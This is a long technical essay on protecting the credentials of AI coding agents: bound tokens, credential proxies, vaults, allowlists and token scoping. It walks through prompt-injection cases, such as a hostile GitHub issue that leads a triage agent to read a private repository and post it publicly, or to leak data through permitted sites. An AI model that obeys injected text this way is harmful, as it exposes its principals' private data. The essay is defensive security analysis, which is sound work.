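Suppose GitHub accepted only bound tokens, and the triage agent's maintainer kept the private key in a TPM. A stranger who hijacked the agent through an issue could still make it quote a private repository in a public reply. The agent's client would attach the token and get a signature from the TPM, just as it does for the maintainer's own requests.

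### What the designers of bound tokens concede

Fett and colleagues exclude misuse through the client from the scope of DPoP, the standard in which the client signs a proof for each request. They warn that once an adversary can run code inside the client, "the security of DPoP is no longer guaranteed". Even if the key can't be exported, the adversary can get new proofs whenever the client is online and use them on the victim's device or elsewhere.

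W3C makes a similar concession about DBSC, which keeps browser cookies short-lived and renews them with a key usually stored in hardware. According to its draft, DBSC won't prevent temporary access by an attacker on the user's device, because the ability to sign "will likely still be available for any program running as the user". W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer* notes that malware on many operating systems can use the security chip as a signing oracle, a component that signs whatever a program submits without revealing the key.

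A coding agent without a sandbox normally runs under the conditions that W3C, which had malware in mind, treats as a compromised device.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of security in systems with several agents, lists token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition of the confused deputy that shows why binding doesn't help. Let Priv(X) be the set of things X has permission to do, each written as a pair (*o*, *r*) of an object and a right over it. A user U confuses a deputy D when

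(*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(U), (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(D), and D exercises (*o*, *r*) as a consequence of U's request.

In the triage example, U is the stranger, D is the agent, *o* is a private repository and *r* is the right to read it. Binding the token to a key makes it hard for anyone except D to use the token. But it doesn't remove (*o*, *r*) from Priv(D) or let the server check whose request led D to act. So all three conditions can hold for a hardware-bound token, as they can for a bearer token.

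### Four attacks from inside a web page

The fullest published analysis of an attacker inside an OAuth client concerns web pages. *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, by Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, assumes that hostile JavaScript is already running in the page with the same privileges as the page's own code, and describes four attacks. The IETF published the document in August 2026 as a Best Current Practice, its label for recommended methods (RFC Editor, *BCP 212, RFC 10017 on OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, 2026).

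In single-execution token theft, the hostile code reads the application's current tokens and sends them to the attacker once. Parecki and colleagues recommend narrow scopes and short lifetimes, which make a stolen access token less useful to the attacker. For refresh tokens they recommend rotation, in which the server replaces the token at every use and treats reuse of an old one as a sign of theft. Binding the tokens adds further protection. They warn against judging a defence by this attack alone, since it is the simplest one.

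In persistent token theft, the hostile code stays in the page and keeps sending the attacker the newest tokens. Short token lifetimes help little while the browser is online. Rotation can fail because the attacker can wait until the application has stopped using its latest refresh token, so the server never receives the same token twice. Binding tokens to a key still works if the page's code can't export that key, because using the tokens requires signatures that only the user's browser can make.

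An attacker can also ignore the existing tokens and obtain new ones. The user is usually still logged in at the authorization server, so hostile code can start another login in the background, and the server may issue tokens without asking the user anything. DPoP doesn't prevent this because the attacker can bind the new tokens to their own key. Short token lifetimes and rotation don't prevent it either. Requiring the user's approval for every login would stop the silent version of this attack, but Parecki and colleagues consider that impractical. It would disrupt single sign-on, and users who had to approve constantly would start approving without looking.

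In the fourth attack, proxying requests via the user's browser, the hostile code sends requests from the page without stealing the token. The page or the browser attaches the token as usual, so the server can't distinguish these requests from legitimate ones. According to Parecki and colleagues, it is commonly accepted that no application-level security measure can stop this.

One recommended architecture, the "backend for frontend", defeats the other three attacks. A server component holds the tokens and forwards the page's requests, while the browser holds only a cookie that scripts can't read. The page then has no tokens to steal, whether once or continually. An attacker can't get tokens by starting a new login either, because the authorization server issues them only to a backend that presents its own credentials. Hostile code can still send requests through the backend, which will add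 the token to them. Credential proxies apply much the same design to agents.

Isolating tokens doesn't stop an attacker who can log in again. Parecki and colleagues reject a design that keeps tokens in a service worker, a background script that the page's code can't read. The service worker protects the tokens it holds, but hostile code can bypass it and run a fresh login to get a separate set.

### How a hijacked agent differs from a hostile script

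A hijacked agent and a hostile script look alike to the server because both send requests through the legitimate client. They differ in several ways on the user's machine, and some of these differences help the defender.

An agent is less reliable for an attacker than a script because it may refuse the injected instructions, misunderstand them or recognize the attack partway through. Recent models resisted most injections in coding tests, and a long attack gives the model more chances to stop.

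However, the attacker may need the agent's cooperation only once. In the 0DIN demonstration, the attacker ended up with a shell on the developer's machine. The model's resistance to manipulation can help prevent this, but once the attacker has a shell, they no longer need to persuade the agent, and W3C's warning about malware applies in full.

The harness is a more dependable advantage because a prompt injection changes what the model proposes but not the harness's code. The harness can still block a command, ask the user or keep a key away from the shell, provided that the agent's commands can't alter the harness or its settings. Hostile JavaScript, by contrast, shares the page with the application's code and can disable the application's checks, so the pessimism about application-level defences is partly specific to web pages. Harness checks also have flaws, as Meged's attacks showed.

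An attacker can reach more through an agent's shell than through a script in a web page. A browser stops a page from reading the user's files, and it lets servers refuse requests from pages on other sites. In an example from Parecki and colleagues, an administration server would accept a page's token but rejects the page's requests because they come from the wrong web address. The browser enforces that rule, so a shell command can avoid it by contacting the server directly.

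What an agent can access also affects how well a "non-exportable" key is protected. Browsers let a page create a private key that its scripts can use but not copy. Parecki and colleagues point out that the relevant web standard doesn't require the browser to keep this key in a TPM, or even to encrypt it on disk. The key might therefore be readable to a program that can open the browser's files, as an agent with a shell often can. Anyone relying on such a key should check whether programs outside the browser can read it.

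An agent may also have more ways to obtain new tokens, as in RyotaK's attack on Anthropic's workflow. *Delegation Without Trust* treats the general case as a separate threat, in which injected text makes an agent request a broader scope than its task needs.

Parecki and colleagues rank stolen refresh tokens as the most severe consequence of an attack, followed by stolen access tokens and then a hijacked client. The hijacked client comes last because an attacker who acts through the page has to work within its restrictions. That order doesn't always hold for agents. A stolen token that covers one repository may do less harm than a hijacked shell that can use every token on the maintainer's machine.

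### Which properties of a token survive

The table below compares exfiltration, where the attacker wants to use the token elsewhere, with misuse by an agent inside the trusted session. The comparison assumes the rest of the system works as intended.

| Property | Against exfiltration | Against in-session misuse | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy (the agent can't read the token) | Works | Fails | The agent has nothing to send, but the program that attaches the token also attaches it to a hijacker's request |
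| Key binding | Works if the key doesn't leak too | Fails | The agent's own client makes the signature |
| Non-exportable key | Works for tokens bound to that key | Fails | The key can't leave, but it signs for any program with access to it |
| Freshness (server nonces and challenges) | Helps | Fails | Old proofs stop working, but a running agent can get new ones |
| Scope | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | The server refuses actions outside the scope, whoever asks |
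| Audience | Limits the damage | Helps a little | The token fails at other servers, but the agent may have other tokens for those |
| Lifetime | Limits the time | Helps only if the agent can't renew the token | A copy expires, while a running client keeps getting replacements |
| User presence | Works if every use needs approval | Helps | A person has to act, but may approve the wrong request |

Secrecy, binding, non-exportable keys and freshness help the server establish who is sending a request. During in-session misuse, the request comes from the expected sender, so these checks pass. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, similarly notes that DPoP governs who holds a token but not which actions the token legitimately authorizes.

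Scope is different because the server checks each requested action against it. If the triage agent's token allowed it only to label and answer issues in one public project, a hijacker could still make it post abuse or mislabel bugs, but the server would refuse to show it a private repository, however convincing the text in the issue was. This protection works regardless of the model, the harness or where the key is stored, but only if the agent can't reach a broader token, which is hard to ensure on a machine full of credentials.

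Short access token lifetimes protect less when an attacker controls the client, because clients renew their tokens automatically. In an example from Parecki and colleagues, access tokens last ten minutes, but refresh tokens allow renewal for eight hours after the user logs in. A thief who copies one access token can use it for at most ten minutes, while a hijacker who controls the client has up to eight hours.

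*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a system that combined several of these properties. It kept private keys in hardware and let agents request signatures through an MCP tool. The keys never entered a program that an agent could reach, which ruled out key theft. But the system signed any request that arrived through a valid session, whether or not the operator wanted it signed.

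They then added checks on the session's identity, the permitted scope, the content to be signed, the apparent intent and the origin of the data. With these checks, the protection against a confused deputy is deterministic if the operator has committed to a target in advance. Otherwise the system has to ask a human. An operator can easily specify which repository a nightly job should sign for, but the maintainer of a triage agent can commit to much less in advance because the agent's work depends on what strangers report.

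### One request from the server's side

Suppose the triage agent sends one request to read a file in one of the maintainer's private repositories. GitHub's personal access tokens are bearer tokens, so for comparison, suppose GitHub also offered DPoP tokens, with the key stored either in a file or in a TPM. In each case, the token's scope covers the repository.

When a request carries a bearer token, the server checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the file, then returns the file. It does the same if the request comes from a thief's computer. The network address will be different, but the bearer token standard doesn't require the server to refuse the request for that reason.

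The server also checks the DPoP proof when a token is bound, and a thief who copied only the token can't produce a valid proof. If the private key was in a file the agent could read, the thief may have copied it too, and then every check passes.

A TPM removes that possibility, so an attacker on another machine can succeed only with proofs that the hijacked agent has obtained from the TPM.

| Token | Request from another machine | Request from the hijacked agent |
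|---|---|---|
| Bearer | The server accepts it | The server accepts it |
| Bound, with the key in a readable file | The server refuses it, unless the sender has copied the key or the agent supplies proofs | The server accepts it |
| Bound, with the key in a TPM | The server refuses it, unless the agent supplies proofs | The server accepts it |

The last column is the same for all three tokens. Suppose the maintainer asks the agent on Monday whether a private repository contains the same bug as the public project, and the agent opens a file there to check. On Tuesday, a hostile issue leads the agent to open the same file. The agent's two requests for the file can be identical except for their timestamps and one-time identifiers.

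The difference is in the prompt, which is on the maintainer's machine, where GitHub has no access to it. GitHub might detect the agent posting private code in a public comment, but it would have to compare two requests that are each within the token's scope. A harness has more information because it handles both the issue text and the command that follows, but it still has to decide whether the text caused the command, a judgement the model has just got wrong.

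### Whether binding is still worth the trouble

Binding may look pointless if the server accepts the hijacked agent's request whichever token the maintainer uses. Web developers argued about this in 2020 on the OAuth working group's mailing list. Jim Manico, a security trainer, wrote that cross-site scripting (XSS) is "game over no matter how you slice it" and that cryptography doesn't help, because the attacker can force the client to make requests. Campbell (2020), one of DPoP's designers, replied that this put Manico in the "XSS Nihilism" camp.

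Philippe De Ryck and Campbell discussed whether a DPoP proof should include a hash of the access token. De Ryck, who later co-wrote the guidance on browser-based applications, thought that changing the proof would do little to stop an attacker already inside the page. Campbell largely agreed but noted that the hash would prevent prolonged access while the victim was offline, and was "on the fence" about whether this justified the added complexity. The published standard includes the hash, so its designers accepted some extra complexity to shorten an attack they couldn't prevent.

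Google defended binding on similar grounds in its 2024 DBSC announcement, arguing that attackers would have to act on the user's device, where antivirus software and company administrators have a better chance of finding them. According to W3C's explainer, removing malware from the browser should also end the attacker's ability to act as the victim once the last short-lived cookie expires.

Binding is still useful because it forces the attacker to keep access to the device, although some of the abuse may come from another machine. According to the explainer, an attacker with continuing access can keep collecting fresh cookies, and each one works elsewhere until it expires. DPoP proofs can be used elsewhere in the same way.

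When an attacker moves onto the device, software there has more to detect, but the server loses useful clues such as an unfamiliar network address. A participant in the 2020 discussion thought attackers might find it appealing to work through the victim's browser. Their requests would be mixed with the user's own, making them harder to distinguish or block, and the browser might already be inside a company's firewall.

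There isn't much evidence yet on how this works in practice. Ackerman and colleagues didn't quantify the drop in session theft under DBSC. Even that figure would have left out attackers who had switched to misusing sessions on the device, so it couldn't have shown how often defenders catch them there.

Binding also protects against leaks that don't involve a hijacked client. Fett and colleagues mention several, including Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that exposed the memory of web servers. *AI Identity* argues that this protection matters more for agents than for people, because agents' tokens typically last longer and pass through more intermediaries, tool servers and sub-agents.

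### An agent that runs all day

Here, DBSC relies on someone or something eventually noticing the attacker and ending the access. A person using a browser may notice a strange page or an unexpected message, and they close the laptop in the evening. Google says DBSC refreshes its cookies only while the user is actively using the session, but an unattended agent working through a browser could keep the session active all night.

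Suppose a stranger hijacks the triage agent at 18:00, and the maintainer discovers this and stops it at 09:00 the next morning. With a hardware-bound token, the stranger has had 15 hours of access. If the agent had instead leaked a bearer token with 30 days left, the stranger could have used it for all 30 days unless someone noticed the leak and revoked it.

Cutting the attacker's time from 30 days to 15 hours removes most of the benefit for someone who hopes to follow a company's private development for weeks. But an attacker who wants one copy of a private repository probably needs only minutes, so the shorter time makes no difference.

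On-device detection is also weaker for a hijacked agent than for malware. Antivirus software looks for hostile programs, but the maintainer installed this one, and it is running the same tools it runs every day. The harness handles each command and the text that the agent read beforehand, so it can save a record that malware rarely leaves. An investigator can use that record to find the hostile issue and see what followed, but it helps to end an attack only if a person or a monitoring program reads it in time.

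A triage agent's narrow job makes such monitoring easier. An agent that answers public issues rarely has a reason to open a private repository, while a developer might open any of their own on an ordinary day. An alert when the agent opens one would catch the hijacking in this example and should produce few false alarms. The alert would be much less useful for a general coding agent, whose normal work includes reading private code.

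The maintainer can also make access end sooner. Codex's harness resends the conversation to the model at every step, so a hostile issue read in the morning could still influence the agent in the afternoon. If the harness instead starts a new conversation for each issue, the hostile text is gone when that job finishes, and a hijacking might last minutes instead of hours. This fails if the agent has saved the instructions in a file that later jobs read, or has started a program that keeps running. The issue also remains on GitHub, so the agent may read it again when it searches for duplicates.

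Finally, stopping the agent ends the attacker's access only if the agent couldn't obtain a credential that outlives the session. A background login in a web page carries the same danger, because the attacker gets new tokens bound to their own key. If the triage agent can create tokens, add login keys to the maintainer's account or approve another application, an attacker who controls it for a few minutes can gain access that lasts for months. Hardware binding on the original token doesn't prevent this. The maintainer needs a token that lacks those permissions, and a server that requires a person's approval before it issues new credentials.

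## Keeping the token out of the agent's reach: proxies and vaults

A bound token protects its owner only if the server checks the binding, and GitHub doesn't do that for personal access tokens. The triage agent's maintainer can still protect an ordinary bearer token by keeping it away from the agent. A credential proxy is a separate trusted program that adds the real token to the agent's requests after they leave the sandbox. The proxy usually gets the token from a vault, a protected store that the agent can't read.

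### One request through the proxy

Docker, a company best known for software that runs programs in isolated containers, also makes sandboxes for coding agents. Docker's *Architecture* follows one authenticated request through six steps. Suppose the triage agent runs in such a sandbox and wants to post a reply to an issue:

1. The agent prepares a request to GitHub. Where the token would normally go, it has only a placeholder, such as the text "proxy-managed".
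2. The request leaves the sandbox and reaches a proxy on the maintainer's computer.
3. The proxy checks whether the network policy permits the destination. If it doesn't, the request stops here.
4. The proxy finds the credential that belongs to this destination.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.
6. GitHub's response returns to the agent through the proxy.

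Suppose a hostile issue tells the agent to send its GitHub token to a stranger's server. The agent can only send the placeholder, and the proxy may well block the request because of its destination. If the request gets through, the stranger receives only the placeholder, which is useless. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy adds the GitHub token only to requests for six domains that belong to GitHub and its Copilot service.

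With a proxy, GitHub receives an ordinary request with an ordinary token and doesn't have to change anything. This makes a proxy much easier to adopt than DPoP or mutual TLS, which need support from the server. A proxy also works with pasted API keys, which those standards leave unprotected.

### Three published designs

In April 2026, Anthropic published the design of Managed Agents, a service that runs agents in its cloud. At first, the harness and the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection could then expose the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who got the tokens could start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic doubted that narrowing the tokens' scopes would be enough as models became more capable, so it moved the tokens out of the sandbox.

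For Git, the service uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox, and sets up the connection so the agent can upload and download code without handling the token. For other tools, OAuth tokens stay in a vault. When Claude calls an MCP tool, a dedicated proxy identifies the session, fetches the right credential and calls the outside service. The harness never receives the credential either.

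The April description is unclear about where the Git token is kept after set-up. An agent with a shell can usually read a repository's settings, so a token stored there would be easy to steal. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) says that tokens for GitHub repositories are also kept in the separate vault.

Many command-line tools read a key from an environment variable and can't use an MCP proxy. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes support for these tools, added in June. The variable in the sandbox holds a placeholder, and the service substitutes the real key when a request leaves for a domain the customer has approved. This part of the service now works much like Docker's.

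GitHub's design, from March 2026, is for Agentic Workflows, which run in GitHub Actions. Cline's triage agent ran in GitHub Actions too, where by default every part of a job can read the same secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* sets the goal of giving agents "zero access to secrets" and divides the job among several containers:

- The agent has its own container, with no tokens for the model or for MCP servers.
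- A firewall controls which sites the agent can reach.
- An MCP gateway starts the MCP servers and holds their credentials, including the GitHub token.
- A proxy holds the key for the language model and forwards the agent's requests to it.

A coding agent also needs compilers and other programs from the machine it runs on, so GitHub lets it read the machine's file system but covers selected paths with empty folders. The protection therefore depends on covering every path where an earlier step might have left a secret. GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds that a flaw in the firewall, the gateway, the container software or the operating system's kernel could break the separation.

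Docker's sandboxes run on the user's computer. Each is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the agent has full administrative rights inside it. The proxy runs outside the virtual machine and normally keeps the tokens in the operating system's keychain.

| | Anthropic Managed Agents | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's commands run | A container in Anthropic's cloud | A container on a GitHub Actions machine | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
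| Where the tokens are | A vault outside the sandbox | The containers for the MCP gateway and the model proxy | The user's keychain |
| What the agent gets instead | MCP tools, or a placeholder | MCP tools, and an address for reaching the model | Mainly placeholders |

The last row matters if an attacker hijacks the agent. An agent with a placeholder can send any request to a permitted domain, and the proxy will authenticate it. An agent that reaches a service only through MCP tools can do only what those tools offer. In GitHub's example, the agent can read issues and search code, but it can't delete a repository because that tool is blocked.

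*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) goes further by using a trusted broker that gives the agent permission for specific actions instead of access to a service. The broker accepts only web requests that fit a set pattern, and it carries out SSH actions itself. Jin and colleagues have built a prototype and planned an evaluation covering prompt injection and tool misuse.

### Kenney and colleagues' test of a vault

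In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (the "tokens" here are text tokens), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a vault hides a credential. The vault, Corvic Security Vault, is a product of Corvic AI, where they work.

They describe how a credential leaks in five stages:

1. **Introduction:** someone puts a reusable secret in a prompt, a source file or a tool's configuration.
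2. **Propagation:** the system copies it into conversation histories, logs, memory stores and generated code.
3. **Trigger:** a prompt injection, a malicious tool or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. **Execution:** the secret authorises a harmful action, such as deleting or publishing data.
5. **Persistence:** the secret keeps working outside the original session.

A vault can eliminate the first two stages, because a secret that never reaches the model or the agent's environment can't be copied from there. But Kenney and colleagues stress that this doesn't deal with the last two. An agent with no secret can still call a destructive operation that the vault will authenticate.

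In Corvic's system, the agent's code names a connector, such as the one for GitHub. A trusted component outside the sandbox then adds the credential to requests for that connector's registered server. Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, each with one connector and a fixed set of probes whose expected results they wrote down in advance.

The first experiment used a connector for FRED, a source of economic data, and mainly searched for exposed secrets. The probes checked the environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files. They also tried to get credentials from the internal services that Amazon's and Google's clouds provide to programs running on them. To test whether the vault would attach a credential to requests to the wrong server, they contacted three "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive.

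The second experiment used GitHub. A request for the user's account details succeeded even though the code that sent it contained no credential, which showed that the vault had supplied one. The probes again checked the environment and two echo services for the credential.

None of the probes found a secret. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables matched the patterns for a credential, and none of the 12 file locations existed. The requests to the cloud services timed out after six seconds. In both experiments, OpenAI's server rejected a request because it carried no credential, so the vault hadn't sent one there either. All 16 scored probes, in seven categories, gave the expected result.

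The FRED connector didn't work. Corvic's vault was set to send the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the request URL, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored function and security separately, so this failure isn't one of the 16 results. They present it as evidence that a vault can store a credential safely and still be misconfigured.

The failure also somewhat weakens the first experiment. Because no request to FRED succeeded, there is no proof that the vault was supplying a credential during that run. The echo services may have received none only because the vault wasn't sending one anywhere. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because its connector worked.

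### What 16 probes can't show

Kenney and colleagues call their study a small functional check and warn against treating the result as a pass rate. They chose the probes deliberately and didn't repeat them to measure variation. Even with 16 randomly chosen probes, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05.

The tests didn't cover several likely weak points: servers that redirect requests, OAuth token renewal, MCP sessions, browser tools, and registered servers that an attacker has compromised. The search for secrets relied on known patterns, so it could have missed a credential in an unfamiliar format.

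The experiments tested whether code in the sandbox could find the credential or get it sent to the wrong place. They did not test misuse of the GitHub connector, which is the most important omission for hijacked agents. Kenney and colleagues consider a standard prompt-injection benchmark the most valuable next step.

They did estimate how much a vault reduces eight risks. Each score is likelihood multiplied by impact, both rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25.

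| Threat | Score without a vault | Score with a vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong server | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

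The product's makers assigned these scores by judgement, so the scores rank the threats but don't measure them. A fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean that a vault halves the number of successful injections. Still, the order is plausible. Connectors with too many permissions have the highest remaining score because moving a token into a vault doesn't change what the token allows. Indirect injection comes second because it influences the agent's choice of action, which the vault doesn't control.

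### Network allowlists

A proxy keeps the token from leaving, but the agent could still leak private code that the token let it fetch. A credential proxy is therefore usually paired with an allowlist of sites the agent may contact, and the sandbox refuses connections to all others.

To enforce the list, the sandbox must stop programs from bypassing the proxy. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, shows that checking connections alone isn't enough, because installing a software package and sending stolen data both look to the operating system like an encrypted connection to some address. AgentBouncer therefore blocks all outside connections except those to its own proxy, which checks each request's method, full address and contents.

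Some independent evidence suggests that such barriers hold. Pluto Security, a security firm, tested Managed Agents, as it stood in April 2026, from inside the sandbox. Direct connections failed even after the testers removed the proxy settings, and the proxy checked every request against the customer's list. The testers also found that credentials in the vault never entered the sandbox. These tests came before Anthropic added placeholders, so they don't cover that feature.

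The controls only help customers who turn them on. Pluto Security found that Managed Agents allowed connections to the whole internet by default. Containers for OpenAI's hosted shell tool start with no outside access, but its hosted agent sandboxes usually start with full access. Docker's sandboxes permitted most of the internet by default in March 2026, according to Docker's *Network policies*, but by October they blocked every site the policy didn't list.

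Even a strict allowlist can let data leak, because many reputable sites publish material from anyone. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives package registries, code-hosting sites and online documents as examples. If a hijacked agent can write to a permitted site and the attacker can read what it wrote, the allowlist doesn't stop the leak. The Hugging Face flaw in Claude Code was a variation on this.

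Broad lists make the problem worse. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in restricted environments, used a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for the web version of Claude Code, including GitHub's site for sharing snippets of text and code. Docker warns that its defaults include wildcards, such as one for all of Google's APIs, which covers far more than AI services.

PromptArmor recommends listing exact addresses, because anyone can rent a server whose address matches a wildcard entry for a cloud company. OpenAI's restricted mode for hosted agents requires a list of one to 100 exact names. A proxy that examines whole requests can be stricter, for example by letting the agent download from a site but not upload to it.

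Even the strictest list can't close this route for the triage agent, which has to post public replies on GitHub.

### What the proxy still authenticates

Suppose a hostile issue gets the triage agent to open a file in a private repository and quote it in a reply. The agent sends both requests to GitHub with the placeholder. Because GitHub is a permitted destination, the proxy adds the token to each request. GitHub returns the file and then publishes the reply.

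The proxy has become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. According to Pluto Security, Anthropic's vault shifts the attack from stealing any token to misusing the tools' existing permissions.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI in healthcare, also concludes that an attacker who takes over an agent gets access to its proxy but not to the credentials behind it. The proxy limits how often the agent can send requests, where they can go and how large they can be. These limits could slow down someone copying a large database, but a single private file would probably fit within them.

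Other programs in the sandbox can also use the proxy. GitHub warns against relying on its model proxy to tell callers apart once arbitrary code is running in the agent's container. A malicious package that the agent installs could therefore send requests through the proxy without manipulating the model.

The proxy still gives the maintainer much of the benefit of a non-exportable key, and GitHub doesn't have to change anything. Although GitHub's token is an ordinary bearer token, a stranger who hijacks the agent loses access once the maintainer stops it, as with a hardware-bound token.

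This benefit disappears if the agent can use the proxy to obtain a new credential. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that its substitution works only on outgoing requests. If a program in the sandbox uses a stored secret to request a session token, the new token reaches the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to request the session token themselves and put it in the vault.

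### Handling encrypted traffic

A proxy must decrypt an encrypted request before it can add a token. The sandbox therefore has to accept the proxy's certificates in place of GitHub's, so the administrator must install an extra certificate authority there.

Some programs refuse to connect because they accept only a particular certificate from the real server. Docker can let their encrypted traffic pass straight through, but the proxy then can't add credentials or see what the agent sends. Other programs ignore the settings that direct traffic to a proxy. Anthropic's example is a standard function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript. An administrator can redirect such traffic at the network level, but in Docker's sandboxes, traffic redirected this way gets the policy check without a credential, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*.

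A developer will usually notice only that a tool has failed to log in. The quickest fix is to put the real token in the sandbox, which removes the protection. A custom tool or MCP server outside the sandbox avoids much of this trouble because it makes its own authenticated connection, so nothing needs to intercept the traffic. But the developer has to provide one for each service, while a proxy can handle most web services in the same way.

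Whoever runs an intercepting proxy can also read what passes through it. Docker's sandboxes run the proxy on the user's own computer. Anthropic runs the one for Managed Agents, and Pluto Security notes that Anthropic can see the contents of an agent's outgoing requests. A company with strict confidentiality rules might reasonably object to this even if it trusts Anthropic with its tokens.

Placeholders also fail when a program has to calculate something from the secret. According to Anthropic's documentation, programs that must sign requests with the secret, as some Amazon services require, will produce invalid signatures. DPoP would have a similar problem, because a program that has only the placeholder would put the wrong hash in its proofs. The proxy would have to create the proof itself, as Google Cloud's gateway does for its agents.

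### Settings that let the real token through

A sandbox with a credential proxy may still contain real tokens. Pluto Security found that an agent could read ordinary environment variables, files the customer had shared with the sandbox, and its own standing instructions. Anthropic's vault protects only the secrets customers put in it.

Docker has a mode that gives the agent a private copy of a repository and stops it from changing the original. The agent can still read everything in the original's folder, including files that Git is set to ignore. Developers often keep secrets in these files to avoid uploading them by accident.

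Logging in can also put a token in the sandbox. Docker's proxy can normally handle an OAuth login so that the real token stays outside, but one setting turns this off and passes the token through to the sandbox. Docker doesn't support the protected login for third-party agents, so if the user logs in from inside the sandbox, the real token stays there.

Anthropic lets customers limit the secret behind a placeholder to certain hosts or allow it everywhere. If they allow it everywhere, Anthropic says, only the sandbox's general network policy limits where the secret can go. Customers can also choose whether the proxy substitutes the secret in a request's headers, its body or both. The default is both, though most services need only the header. Anthropic considers the body the greater risk because it often contains material that the agent has been working with.

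A sandboxed agent may be able to use SSH keys without going through the proxy. By default, Docker lets any program in the sandbox request signatures from the user's ssh-agent. If the maintainer's SSH key can push code to every repository, a hijacked triage agent may be able to as well, even if the GitHub token behind the proxy is read-only. A maintainer who doesn't need SSH in the sandbox should turn off this access.

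Since so many settings can undermine the protection, it makes sense to test the sandbox before trusting it. *Permission Denied* confirmed before each run that forbidden operations and common workarounds failed, and that permitted operations still worked. Similar checks for exposed credentials, like those in the Corvic experiments, would catch a token left in an environment variable or a common file location.

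### A concentrated target

Without a vault, credentials tend to end up in many places. An audit in *Caging the Agents* found them in shell start-up files, project folders, and configuration files that any user on the machine could read. Keeping them in one place makes them easier to protect and replace. Anthropic's vault, for example, can pass a replacement token to agents that are already running.

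However, an attacker who breaks into the vault may get every secret in it at once. Kenney and colleagues cite an incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for applications on its site. In June 2024 it advised the affected users to replace their credentials. The disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every secret, but users had to treat them all as exposed.

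Anthropic encrypts the credentials in its vaults and requires a signed request to retrieve them. But someone can misuse a vault without decrypting the credentials. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that anyone with an API key for a team's shared workspace could use any of that workspace's vaults in a new session.

hi120ki, in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, explains what this means for a team. Suppose Alice stores a token for her notes. Bob, a colleague, can start an agent with Alice's vault instead of his own, and the agent will read and change Alice's notes with her permissions. No prompt injection is necessary. hi120ki recommends that only administrators have direct access to the vaults, and has published an interface through which other users can register only their own credentials.

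The same concern applies to a proxy on a developer's laptop. Docker normally stores secrets in the keychain, but on Linux machines without one it stores them in a file that any program running as the user can read. The agent in the sandbox can't reach that file, but another agent running outside the sandbox under the same account could.

Vaults also don't reduce a token's permissions. hi120ki points out that if a Slack token can both read channels and post messages, Anthropic's vault can't limit it to reading. The customer has to ask Slack for a read-only token.

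## Limiting what a valid token can do

A stranger who hijacks the triage agent can do anything its token permits, even if a proxy holds the token. The maintainer can give the agent a token that permits less, or have another program check the agent's requests before they reach GitHub. These defences still work when a request comes from the right machine with a valid token and signature, and only its content is wrong.

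### Narrowing the triage agent's token

The triage agent started with the maintainer's classic personal access token. With a fine-grained token, the maintainer can limit the agent to the public project and choose what it may do there. GitHub has separate permissions for writing to issues and for writing to a repository's contents, including its code.

| The agent's token | Can it read private repositories? | Can it change the project's code? | Can it label and answer issues? |
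|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-grained, public project only, can write to code and issues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-grained, public project only, can write to issues | No | No | Yes |

Each step takes something away from a hijacker, and the narrowest token leaves only the project's public issues.

This restriction also prevents the agent from checking whether a private repository has the same bug. The maintainer could give that job to a separate session with its own read-only token, as long as that session never reads text from strangers.

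A token also can't be narrower than the permissions the service offers. GitHub uses the same permission for adding a label, posting a comment and opening an issue, so the maintainer can't create a token that lets the agent label issues but not comment on them.

### Limiting where a token works

A token's scope usually specifies what the client may do, but not where. The token's audience specifies the server for which it is valid. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) defines a way for the client to name that server when it requests a token.

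In one example, a user has approved access to a calendar on one server and contacts on another. The client requests a token for the calendar server and gets one that lasts an hour and has only the calendar scope. If a malicious calendar server sent this token to the contacts server, the contacts server would refuse it.

If a client names several servers in one request, the token permits every requested scope at every server. With two scopes and two servers, it permits four combinations, even if the client needs only two. Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name one server at a time, because any server that receives a bearer token with several audiences can use it at the others.

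These limits protect less against a hijacked agent than against dishonest servers. In the calendar example, the refresh token still covers everything the user approved, and the client later uses it to get a token for the contacts server. A hijacker who controls the refresh token can do the same. These limits are more useful if a separate program, such as a credential proxy, keeps the refresh token and decides which access tokens to request.

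### Authorizing one described transaction

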